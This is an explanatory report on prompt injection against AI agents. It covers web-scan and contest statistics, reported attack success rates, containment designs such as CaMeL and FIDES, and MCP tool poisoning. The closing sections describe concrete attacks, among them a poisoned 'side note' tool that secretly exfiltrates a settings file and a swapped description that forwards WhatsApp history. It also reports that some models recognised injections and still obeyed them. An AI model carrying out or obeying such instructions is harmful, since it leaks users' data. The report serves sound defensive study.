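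Prompt injections don't work every time, which helps defenders during an attack but makes a fix harder to confirm. If a patched program resists an exploit once, it will normally resist the same exploit again under the same conditions. An injection can fail by chance, so the security team has to repeat the test many times. Even 20 tests can miss an attack that still works one time in ten, since it has about a 12% chance of failing all of them.

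## How often injections are tried and how often they work

Most of the attacks described so far are researchers' demonstrations, which prove that an attack worked on a particular product under conditions the researchers chose. They don't show how often attackers try the same thing, or how often it would work against current systems. Evidence about attempts comes mainly from scans of the public web, and evidence about success rates comes mainly from contests and benchmarks.

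### Injections on public web pages

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, and got 27,860 matches. Many were tutorials or articles about prompt injection. After checking the matches, they were left with 12,075 real injections on 9,676 pages (about one page in 124,000) and only 285 hosts.

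To study what injections are meant to do, the researchers added 3,312 more from two search engines for internet-connected machines, bringing the total to 15,387. Of these, 8,894 were written to disrupt the AI system reading them, including 8,469 written to make it produce garbage, such as random numbers. Only 13, on 10 hosts, were written to obtain data. Nine of those were for getting the system prompt and four were for getting other secrets.

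Much of this looks like a dispute between site owners and the companies that collect web text for AI. Site operators placed about 81% of the injections found in Common Crawl themselves. In the combined set, about 4,100 injections tried to stop AI systems from reusing personal details or copyrighted text. Another 3,100 tried to expose bots, for example by asking any AI that fills in a form to include a certain word. Khodayari and colleagues classify garbage text as offensive, though a site owner who feeds it to a scraper may well see it as self-defence.

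Google ran a similar search on several editions of the same archive, using its Gemini model to sort the matches and people to check the results. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no counts, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or several thousand. Google saw few attempts to steal data, and the one example it published was a site owner's experiment. It found no significant use of the data-theft methods researchers published in 2025.

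Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount. The page contained 24 attempts, hidden in various ways, to get an AI ad reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an ad reviewer in real use. Other pages contained instructions for agents to buy running shoes, make a donation or send $5,000 through PayPal.

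Unit 42 classified 14.2% of the attempts in its data as data destruction, which it rates as critical. But it bases severity on the attacker's goal, so a hidden instruction to delete a database is rated critical even if no agent would follow it.

Khodayari and colleagues did test whether models follow injections. They asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of their injections, supplying each page in four formats. By their counts, the models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% for pages supplied as plain text, and 8% for small models. It was 1.1% when the model received the page's code, which often shows that the injected text was hidden. However, a fifth of the runs with page code ended in errors, mostly because the page was too long for the model, so the 1.1% figure somewhat understates how often the models follow injections. In six runs, the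 model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

These were mostly crude instructions that nobody had adapted to a particular model, so the low rate is weak evidence about text that an attacker has revised until it works.

### Why web pages say little about emails

Someone who plants text on a public page doesn't know which assistant will read it, for whom or with which tools, so the text tends to be generic. But an attacker who emails an employee of a company that uses Microsoft 365 Copilot can assume that the assistant can search that employee's mailbox, and so has far more to gain from a careful attempt. A scan of the web would not find that email.

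Common Crawl also leaves out pages behind a login and most social media. It may miss sites that show an injection only to AI visitors, as Ayush Paul's did in the attack on Claude. A search for known English phrases misses encoded text and text in most other languages. Khodayari and colleagues therefore call their count a lower bound.

Victims may not notice a successful attack, since the agent's answer can look harmless, as it usually did in the Silent Egress experiment. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that nobody is stealing data this way. Microsoft's statement that EchoLeak affected no customers is stronger evidence, because a company that runs an assistant can search its own records.

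The number of attempts is also a poor measure of harm, because one email that extracts a login code could do more damage than all 8,469 requests for garbage.

### What counts as success

A prompt injection benchmark usually gives an agent a task in a simulated setting, plants an instruction in something the agent reads, and uses a program to check what the agent did. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark from 2024, pairs ordinary tasks with attackers' goals in a simulated office, bank, travel service and Slack workspace.

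The same benchmark can produce different success rates depending on what counts as a successful attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest based on AgentDojo in which an attack counted only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. Automated attacks in the same study only had to achieve the attacker's goal. An attack that steals a file but ruins the user's summary would therefore count as a success in the automated tests but not in the contest.

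### LLMail-Inject

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which it was even harder to succeed. Participants wrote emails to a simulated assistant, trying to make it send a specific message to a specific address. To succeed, an email had to reach the model's context, get past any detectors and make the model call the email tool with the right recipient and text. Participants knew how the defences worked and received feedback on every attempt, which real attackers often lack. But they could not see the model's answers and did not know the tool's exact name.

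The 839 participants made 461,640 attempts, of which 208,095 were distinct texts. In the first and larger phase, 362,000 of 371,000 emails reached the context. The organisers recorded what the model did even when a detector had flagged the email:

| | Undetected emails | Detected emails |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the model | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Model called the email tool | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| Recipient was also right | 6,100 | 28,600 |
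| Text was also right | 3,000 | 21,400 |

Only the 3,000 attempts in the bottom left cell count as successes, or 0.8% of the total. Damianakis and Psounis report about 2%, but they count distinct texts instead of attempts and include a second contest.

Detectors stopped about seven out of eight emails that would otherwise have worked. It is hard to write an email that both evades detection and gets the model to call the tool. The model called the tool for 19% of the detected emails but only 4% of the undetected ones, probably because wording clear enough for the model to obey is also easier for a detector to recognise.

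The 0.8% understates how vulnerable the assistant was, because teams failed many times before finding an attack that worked. In one scenario, the email had to extract a profit forecast from another message. With GPT-4o-mini as the model and all the defences switched on, 16.6% of the teams that tried this succeeded. Teams that got past a text classifier needed 89 attempts on average, while those that got past a language model acting as the detector needed 506.

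The organisers then improved the defences and ran a second phase. No attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini when all the defences were switched on, although this phase left out the two scenarios in which a search had to find the email.

Both models in the contest are now old, but Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed attacks on newer ones, counting any unauthorised tool call as a success. The attacks succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-5 mini and 22.8% of the time against GPT-5 with extra reasoning, though a detector might have stopped many of them. On earlier agent benchmarks, attacks had succeeded against GPT-5 at most 0.2% of the time, probably because those benchmarks reuse a few fixed templates, while many contest entries read like ordinary work emails. One successful entry was written as a friendly reminder from a stressed colleague who promised pizza and beer.

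### A competition with 41 scenarios

LLMail-Inject tested one kind of assistant with one main goal. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a public competition with 41 scenarios in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. The organisers built a benchmark from 2,679 of the successful attacks, taking up to nine for each combination of model and scenario. For some combinations, nobody found a working attack.

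Every attack in this benchmark has worked at least once, so a model's failure rate on it should be higher than its rate against untested attempts. But the organisers gave each participating AI company all the attack data on its own models. Companies can train on that data, so a model may score well partly because it was trained on these attacks.

New rounds reduce this problem. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan built the competition with British and American government institutes and several AI companies, and ran it repeatedly between late 2025 and August 2026. Its scenarios include data theft, data destruction and unintended payments. A separate public bug bounty is now open for attacks on agents as people use them, which should be more informative about real products than a simulation.

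### Figures from AI companies

AI companies publish system cards, which describe how a new model behaved in testing. The figures below come from cards for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, as reported by VentureBeat for Claude Opus 4.6, Digital Applied (2026) for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* for GPT-5.6.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
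|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, one attempt, no extra safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, by the 200th attempt, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
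| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injections, average over attempts | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Indirect injections, average over attempts | 2.94% |

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker changes in response to the model's defences. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark.

How often attacks succeed depends at least as much on the setting as on the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one coding test, but most attacks succeeded when it operated a computer. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and about 75 times as often on indirect ones.

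The table can't be used to rank the two companies, because each used its own attacks and scenarios. Even comparisons between one company's models can mislead. Opus 4.8 appears more vulnerable to injections in coding than the older Opus 4.6, but the later test may have used stronger attacks. Both companies have since released newer models, covered in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from September.

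### Repeated tries

A low success rate per attempt offers little protection if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 200 | 87% |
| 300 | 95% |

An attacker can send 200 emails for almost nothing, so a 1% attack success rate does not show that an assistant is safe to use with strangers' emails.

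The Opus 4.6 figures show that real attempts are not independent. At 17.8% per attempt, the formula gives a 79% chance of success after eight attempts, but the actual test took 200 attempts to reach 78.6%. The 17.8% average probably combines very easy scenarios with nearly impossible ones, where repeating an attack adds little.

An attacker can also succeed more often than the formula predicts by learning from failures, as the teams in LLMail-Inject did. Defenders can limit this by giving no feedback and blocking a sender after the first few suspicious messages. A published success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of tries the company allowed in its test.

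### Attacks that benchmarks leave out

A good benchmark result applies only to the kinds of attack in the benchmark. Chang and colleagues checked nine benchmarks, including AgentDojo, LLMail-Inject and the one from the 41-scenario competition, against their nine dimensions. Each dimension has two values, so the 36 pairs of dimensions give 144 combinations, such as an instruction that is both hidden and conditional. Nineteen of these combinations (13.2%) did not appear in any of the benchmarks.

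The gaps are mostly among the rarer properties. Each of the 36 pairs of dimensions has four combinations, one of which joins the less common value of each dimension. That combination was missing for 15 of the 36 pairs (41.7%). Large datasets can have gaps too. LLMail-Inject has 208,095 texts but only four scenarios, and the attacker's goal hardly varies between them.

Chang and colleagues then tested whether the gaps matter. They took 40 cases from AgentDojo's simulated office, on which GPT-5.6 Luna had resisted every attack. Another model rewrote them so that each injected instruction was conditional, stayed on the user's topic and changed only the content of an answer or tool call. The attacks succeeded in seven of the 40 new versions (17.5%).

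Defences helped unevenly:

- MELON, which runs the agent again with the user's task masked and so can miss conditional instructions, let eight attacks through, one more than no defence at all.
- A small classifier let three through, but the agent completed only 40% of the users' tasks.
- A language model that removes suspicious instructions also let three through, and the agent completed 90% of the tasks.
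- CaMeL, a design that separates planning from the reading of untrusted text, let one through, but the agent completed only 27.5% of the tasks.

With only 40 cases, the true rate without a defence could plausibly be from about 9% to 32%, and the difference between MELON and no defence could be due to chance. The new versions also changed three properties at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered. A model may misreport a figure more readily than it makes an extra tool call. Still, a developer who had seen only the original 40 cases would have reported a success rate of zero.

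### How good the evidence is for each goal

The evidence differs a good deal between the goals that attackers might have.

| Goal | Attempts outside research | Evidence that it can work |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting an AI system | Thousands of web injections | A low success rate in summary tests; demonstrations of refusals in Copilot and Apple Intelligence |
| False or biased answers | About 1,500 web injections promoting a product, site or person; the fake discount page | Demonstrations on Copilot and Google Docs |
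| Theft of private data | 13 web injections, mostly seeking system prompts | Many demonstrations on real products; contests |
| Unauthorised payments | A few web pages | Mostly laboratory tests |
| Running commands or destroying data | 157 web injections containing commands | Demonstrations on Claude and GitHub Copilot; laboratory tests |
| Lasting changes to memory | No clear cases in the web scans | Demonstrations on ChatGPT and Copilot |
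| Spread between assistants | Failed attempts on Moltbook | Laboratory tests |

Disruption and promotion are the only injection goals that have been common on the open web. The field evidence for them is of attempts, and none of the three field reports identifies a victim.

Data theft has the largest gap between the last two columns. Vendors reproduced many of the demonstrations and changed their products in response, which leaves no real doubt that the attacks worked. It is still unclear how many attackers have used them, and that can't be determined from a scan of public pages. A company deciding whether to give an assistant access to its mail should therefore rely more on the demonstrations than on the 13 web injections.

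By contrast, people have put instructions to make payments on real websites, but the ones Unit 42 found are crude, and an agent could obey them only if its user had given it a way to pay. The evidence that injections can spread between assistants is the weakest, since this has worked only in experiments where the researchers chose the agents, their permissions and how they communicated.

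## Restricting what an injected instruction can reach

Developers can deny an agent the means to carry out harmful instructions, an approach known as containment. They assume that the model will sometimes obey injected instructions, so they use other software to limit what it can do. These limits also interfere with legitimate tasks, so it matters whether the assumption is right.

### The case for containment

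The argument runs as follows:

1. A model receives instructions and data in one stream, and nothing in its architecture keeps them apart.
2. A filter that looks for injections has to judge open-ended language, so it will miss some.
3. Attackers can change their text until it gets through.
4. Models will therefore obey some injections, and developers should limit the damage.

David C takes the first premise furthest, in the December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that developers can only reduce the risk. A system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. David C fears a repeat of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after developers had built databases into many websites without protecting them.

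A learned habit can still be very reliable, so the argument needs the other premises too. OpenAI supports the second premise by comparing detecting a well-made injection to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. One successful injection in *The Attacker Moves Second* was worded as a company policy to delete a file whenever someone rescheduled a meeting. A filter would have to know the company's policies to recognise this as an attack.

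The same paper has the best evidence for the third premise. In it, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to keep attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, rose from 2% with a benchmark's fixed attacks to 96% with adapted ones. Against another defence, MELON, attacks succeeded 76% of the time, or 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

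These attackers had plenty of computing power, and those facing detectors saw the detector's confidence score after each attempt. Someone emailing a stranger's assistant gets no such help. But in a contest, more than 500 people, some with only limited feedback, together succeeded in every scenario tested. The paper still recommends detectors as a lightweight way to block unsophisticated attacks.

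The main reply is that attacks succeed much less often against newer models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacks on systems of cooperating agents with no added defence. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time with GPT-4.1, 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and never with GPT-5.5. The rates above 90% come from older models and probably overstate what the same methods would achieve today.

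However, the 949 attacks were not adaptive, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the zero doesn't show immunity to attacks that are. Containment can also be worthwhile when attacks rarely succeed. A company might accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of a bad summary but not of sending its payroll to a stranger. OpenAI expects that a sufficiently intelligent model could resist manipulation better than a person, yet it still limits what a fooled model can do. It compares this to a shop that caps the refunds its support staff can give, because customers will mislead some of the staff.

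### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, says this kind of data theft requires all three properties that GitHub's tool server combined. Removing any one prevents it, because without private data there is nothing to take, without untrusted content the attacker can't give instructions, and without an outbound channel the data can't leave.

Willison wrote this mainly for people who connect tools themselves. A vendor usually fixes a leak by closing the channel, but no vendor controls the combination of tool servers that a user connects. A single tool can also supply more than one property, as a mailbox does by holding private data and letting anyone write to the assistant.

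The trifecta is a condition for theft, and other kinds of harm need less:

- A false invoice total needs only untrusted content and a user who believes the answer.
- The attack that encrypted customers' email addresses in TrendAI's test needed permission to edit a database, but no data had to leave it.
- The planted memory that made ChatGPT refuse every question did its harm entirely inside the user's own account.

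Willison's claim is about stolen data, so these are not counterexamples. But if a developer used the trifecta as a general safety test and removed every outbound channel, instructions in a stranger's email could still make the assistant empty the mailbox.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the trifecta to cover such cases. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

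- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" includes deletions, payments and edited records. A person or another reliable check must supervise any agent that needs all three properties.

Meta's example is an email assistant. Its developer could remove A by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, or B by running it in a test environment without real data. To restrict C, the developer could let the assistant write only to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft.

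An agent can also change configuration during a session. Meta suggests that it could browse the web first, then gain access to internal systems once it can no longer communicate externally. By Meta's own rule, the agent should also lose the ability to change anything in those systems, because the web text is still in its context.

Meta excludes false answers, which it considers less serious, so an agent with only A and B can still misreport an invoice. Counting properties by session can also miss untrustworthy input carried over in memory. Suppose an assistant saves a note from a stranger's web page on Monday, then starts a new session on Tuesday with that note in its context and access to private files and email. A developer who counts only Tuesday's documents would find two properties when there are three. Saved notes should therefore count as untrustworthy input unless the client can verify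 that they came from the user.

### Separating reading from acting

The Rule of Two applies to a whole session. Finer-grained designs let an agent read untrusted text and still act, by controlling which actions the text can influence. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, summarises a paper by 11 researchers from organisations including IBM, ETH Zurich, Google and Microsoft. The paper describes six such patterns, and agents that follow them can't carry out arbitrary tasks. Its central rule is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

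Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says the document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes has added an instruction to use a different address. An ordinary agent reads the notes into its context, so the attacker could instead have asked it to delete files.

In 2023 Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern, which uses two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never sees untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The quarantined model's answers go into variables, which the privileged model can refer to by name without seeing their content. With this pattern, the notes could no longer cause a deletion. But the quarantined model could still return the attacker's address as Bob's, and the privileged model would send the document there.

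### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, was designed to close this gap. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the system, explain how it works. For the request about Bob, the steps are:

1. The privileged model reads the request but not the notes. It writes a short program that opens the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and emails it.
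2. A special interpreter runs the program. It tags the notes with their source and with who may read them.
3. The quarantined model extracts the name and the address. The interpreter tags both as derived from the notes.
4. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks a policy, such as a rule that the recipient must be a known contact. The attacker's address fails, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user.

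The fixed program prevents added tool calls, and the tags catch the changed address. Without the policy in the fourth step, the program would send the document to whatever address the quarantined model returned.

The program can contain branches, such as one that asks the user which document to use when the notes mention two, but the privileged model has to foresee the need for them. It could not handle a request to do whatever the notes say the user promised, because it would need to read the notes to know which tools to call. Willison also worries that users have to specify and maintain the policies, and that people stop reading approval prompts.

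### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES uses information-flow control, an older technique that labels data and checks the labels before the data goes anywhere (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). In FIDES, an integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it.

When software combines x and y into z, the result is untrusted if either part is, and its readers are those allowed to read both:

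readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ann, Bob and Carol may read the notes and Bob, Carol and Dev may read the document, only Bob and Carol may read text made from both.

FIDES would handle the request about Bob like this:

1. The planning model asks for the notes. FIDES labels them untrusted, stores them in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
2. The planning model has a quarantined model extract the document's name and Bob's address into two more untrusted variables.
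3. It uses the first variable to fetch the document.
4. It asks to email the document to the address in the second variable, and FIDES checks the labels.

If the policy requires the recipient's address to be trusted data, FIDES blocks the email even when the address really is Bob's. If the policy only requires the recipient to already have permission to read both the notes and the document, FIDES allows the email to Bob and blocks one to an outsider.

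Unlike CaMeL, FIDES chooses its steps one at a time, and its planning model may read the contents of a variable. After that, the model's context counts as untrusted, and the policies block consequential actions.

An intermediate option is to limit the quarantined model to answering yes or no, or picking from a short list. A yes or no carries one bit, too little to contain an instruction, so a policy can let the planning model see the answer and still act. But the attacker may control the answer. If the agent asks whether an email contains a meeting request, a planted instruction can make the quarantined model answer yes.

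### What the restrictions cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo. The table shows successful attacks, after they removed misjudged cases, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. All the agents used GPT-4o.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 152 | 75% | 70% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with policy checks | 0 | 37% | 73% | 37.5% | 20% |
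| FIDES, without policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50% | 65% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 0 | 59% | 41% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

With policy checks, FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks and a basic agent completed 42%, which the paper reports as 8% more tasks. The basic agent averaged 84% without checks, about 34 percentage points more than FIDES with them. Some of this loss is unavoidable under the policies, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies forbid. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, lost less because it used the variables better.

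The zeros also depend on unusually good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a company labelling its own data can't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

Two papers on rival defences report results from rerunning CaMeL on AgentDojo. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%). *Kairos* (2026) reports that, with GPT-4.1, 0.4% of attacks succeeded and CaMeL completed about 40% of ordinary tasks. Researchers have less reason to tune a competitor's system than their own, so these completion rates may be somewhat low.

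Peters-Gill and colleagues report more encouraging results. On a benchmark of professional tasks shared among several agents, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They set no security policies, however, so these reductions come from fixing the plan in advance and don't account for emails that a policy would block.

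AgentDojo may also make designs that plan ahead look better than they are. Costa and colleagues count only 5% of its office tasks as requiring the agent to choose its steps based on what it reads. *AgentDyn* (2026) uses more dynamic tasks, and every defended GPT-4o agent it tested completed far fewer of them than the undefended agent did.

### Successors in 2026

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons with an undefended agent are unfair, because real products ask the user before consequential actions. It therefore counts the tasks an agent completes without any approval. Its agent, PRUDENTIA, extends FIDES with a planning model that is given the policies and tries to stay within them. By this measure, the restrictions make an agent more useful. With OpenAI's o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of AgentDojo's tasks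 without approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that had to ask before each consequential action.

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a document instead of approving each action. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But the user then vouches for everything in the email, including any invisible characters, so the client would have to show exactly what the model will receive.

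Peters-Gill and colleagues found that an injected instruction can pass between agents that CaMeL protects individually. In their demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent fetched the data, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. The database contained a planted instruction, and the coordinating agent never let its planning model see the database. But it included the summary in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The researchers propose passing instructions and data between agents separately and keeping the tags on the data. With this change, no attack in their benchmark succeeded, compared with 0.2% when the agents were only protected individually.

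A fixed plan also restricts an attacker less when the agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, because the plan needs many branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes "branch steering", in which an attacker uses deceptive content, such as a fake button, to make the agent take a harmful branch already in its plan. The COBRA defence uses approved maps of a website to tell the site's operations apart. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) lists checking the meaning of free-form text inside a valid request as an open problem.

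The evidence for all these designs comes from benchmarks and demonstrations. In ChatGPT, OpenAI applies a related but narrower idea called source-sink analysis. A source is any way for an attacker to influence the model, and a sink is an ability that is dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. The check on web addresses guards one kind of sink, but it doesn't stop the model from changing its plan after reading a page.

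### What still gets through

In both designs, the document's name comes from the notes. If the attacker changes the name instead of the address, Bob may receive last year's price list. The plan is unchanged, Bob is a known contact and he may read the file, so every check passes. Similarly, if the user had asked for a summary, the quarantined model could write a false or empty one. Costa and colleagues note that a policy could require the message itself to be trusted. Under that policy, the agent could not email a summary of anything a stranger wrote.

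Labels can also be wrong. Suppose the company trusts all internal notes and the attacker has taken over a colleague's account. FIDES would show the notes directly to its planning model, which could then follow any instruction in them. CaMeL is safer here because its planning model doesn't see the notes, whatever their label, but the attacker's address might now count as trusted. Labelling everything untrusted would avoid this mistake but block much more ordinary work. Chang and colleagues conclude that defending against insiders and mislabelled sources still requires a classifier to judge the text itself.

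Kolluri and colleagues assume, as FIDES and CaMeL do, that tool descriptions are trustworthy, and they exclude tool poisoning from their threat model. A malicious description could therefore affect the plan before any of the checks begin.

A correct label can be lost if the agent saves a note to memory without recording where the information came from. FIDES' formal model labels the data that tools write, so a memory tool could keep the original label. The protection then depends on the developer building the memory that way and on every later session enforcing the label.

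The table below matches each attacker goal to restrictions that would block it, provided that software outside the model enforces them and the labels are correct. A developer can instead choose a milder measure, such as asking the user first, and accept some of the risk.

| Attacker's goal | Restriction that removes it | Usefulness lost |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing private data | No outbound channel in a session that contains both private data and strangers' text | The assistant can't send email, open new web addresses or show outside images and links in such sessions |
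| Making payments | The decision to pay, the payee and the amount come only from the user or trusted records | It can't pay a new supplier from an invoice alone |
| Deleting or altering data | Read-only access once strangers' text is in the context | It can't sort incoming mail, close tickets or update records from documents |
| Running harmful programs | Programs run only in a sandbox with no network access and nothing valuable in it | It can't install software or work directly on the user's files |
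| False answers and refusals | No strangers' text in the context | It can't summarise web pages or incoming mail |
| Lasting changes to memory | The client saves only what the user typed | It learns nothing from documents or earlier results |
| Spreading to other assistants | Nothing derived from strangers' text goes into messages or files that other assistants read | It can't reply automatically to mail or share summaries of it |
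| Running up costs | A spending cap for each task, which limits the loss but doesn't prevent it | Long tasks may stop unfinished |

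## What it means to trust a tool server

CaMeL and FIDES treat tool descriptions as trusted, although they are often written by strangers. In *When MCP Servers Attack*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that more than 16,000 MCP servers were publicly available by August 2025, and that large service providers had written only a small minority of them.

Rehberger's warning that "you have to trust the server with tools" rests on a short argument:

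1. When a client connects to a server, the server's tool descriptions enter the context.
2. The model may follow any instruction in the context.
3. The model can call the tools of every connected server.
4. A server may therefore gain the use of all the connected tools, even if nobody calls its own.

### Testing the premises

Tool descriptions enter the model's context in nearly every client. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) read the code of 12 popular frameworks for building agents and found that none deliberately checked descriptions before passing them to the model. Two blocked some attacks by accident, one because it rejected any tool with the same name as another. Loading descriptions only when needed delays the exposure, but an attacker can write a description that seems relevant to most tasks.

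Whether the model follows such text is less certain, because model makers train their models to give text from tools little authority. Shaikh and Montaruli tested this by connecting agents to an honest server and a malicious one, then trying 45 attacks with each of 18 models. The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of runs. The rate was 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro and 0.4% for Claude Fable 5, or about two of more than 500 runs. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in eight of 530 runs, and in 223 runs the model refused and explicitly mentioned the poisoned description. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the text as a prompt injection and then followed it anyway.

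Most of these successes were partial. In about two thirds of them, the agent made the tool call the attacker wanted, but there was no evidence that it had contacted the attacker's server. A secret reached that server in 12.1% of the successes, or roughly 3% of all runs.

The training therefore works well in the best models, at least against a fixed set of attacks. But a poisoned description repeats the attack in every conversation while the server is connected, so even a low success rate leaves some risk.

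The client and the user determine whether the model can call every connected tool. MCP keeps the connections to different servers separate, so one server cannot send messages to another. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* explains that this separation is weaker than it looks, because the model reads text from every server and can carry out one server's instructions with another's tools. A user can limit the tools available to the model by connecting fewer servers at once.

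The argument also leaves out a more direct danger. Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, notes that people usually install MCP servers on their own computers. A server installed this way can read files or install malware without the model's help. The argument mainly matters for servers that run elsewhere, or inside a sandbox, and can reach the user's data only through the model.

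### What the standard requires

The Model Context Protocol's current chapter on tools requires clients to treat a tool's annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Annotations are optional labels that mark a tool as, for example, read-only or potentially destructive. The client's software reads them, so it can easily ignore them. It can't ignore a tool's description, because the model needs the description to decide when to use the tool.

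The standard's advice to distrust descriptions has the same exception, and each client decides which servers to trust. A March 2026 post by the maintainers, Model Context Protocol (2026), acknowledges that most clients trust any server that has been installed and make no further distinctions. The advice has no effect in those clients.

The rule does matter for approval prompts. A client should assume that a tool without annotations can make destructive changes, and so ask the user before running it. Some clients may skip the question for a tool labelled as read-only, which gives a dishonest operator a reason to apply that label. The maintainers give the example of a server that is labelled read-only but deletes the user's files. They recommend network controls or a sandbox for a guarantee.

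The July 2026 version of the standard also allows a server's list of tools to change over time and to depend on the user's account, but not to differ between connections or change as a side effect of earlier requests. A client can therefore compare today's list with yesterday's and treat a difference as a real change. A dishonest operator can break this rule, and even one who follows it could show a clean list to a security company's account and a poisoned one to customers.

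### How a dishonest server can act

In April 2025 Invariant Labs published the attack that gave tool poisoning its name, and Willison gives a simplified version. A tool adds two numbers but has a third parameter for a "side note". Its description contains an instruction for the model to read a private settings file, put the contents in the side note and not mention this to the user. When the user asks for a sum, the server receives the file along with the numbers. The user asked for a sum, so only the arguments would look wrong in an approval prompt. According to Shaikh and Montaruli, the attack worked in Claude Desktop and Cursor.

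A server can also influence the model without receiving a call. In a tool description, Trail of Bits falsely wrote that the user's operating system was an unusual relative of Linux on which every command needed a certain prefix. The prefix was a command that opens the user's home directory to everyone on the computer. Claude Desktop and the other clients that Trail of Bits tested added it to commands they ran through other tools.

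In this case, the user might get an approval prompt for the command but never one for the malicious tool. Trail of Bits adds that people often ask an assistant for help with things they don't know well, so they may not recognise a harmful addition to a command.

Another Invariant Labs demonstration combined a changed description with interference in someone else's tool. The user had connected an honest server for the messaging service WhatsApp and a stranger's server with a "fact of the day" tool. The attack went as follows:

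1. The user approves the stranger's tool, which has a harmless description.
2. The stranger's server replaces the description. According to NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guide from the US National Security Agency, it did so after the tool's second use.
3. The new description contains an instruction about the WhatsApp tool. The model is to send messages to the attacker's number and add the user's recent message history.
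4. The user asks the assistant to send a message, and the history goes to the attacker.

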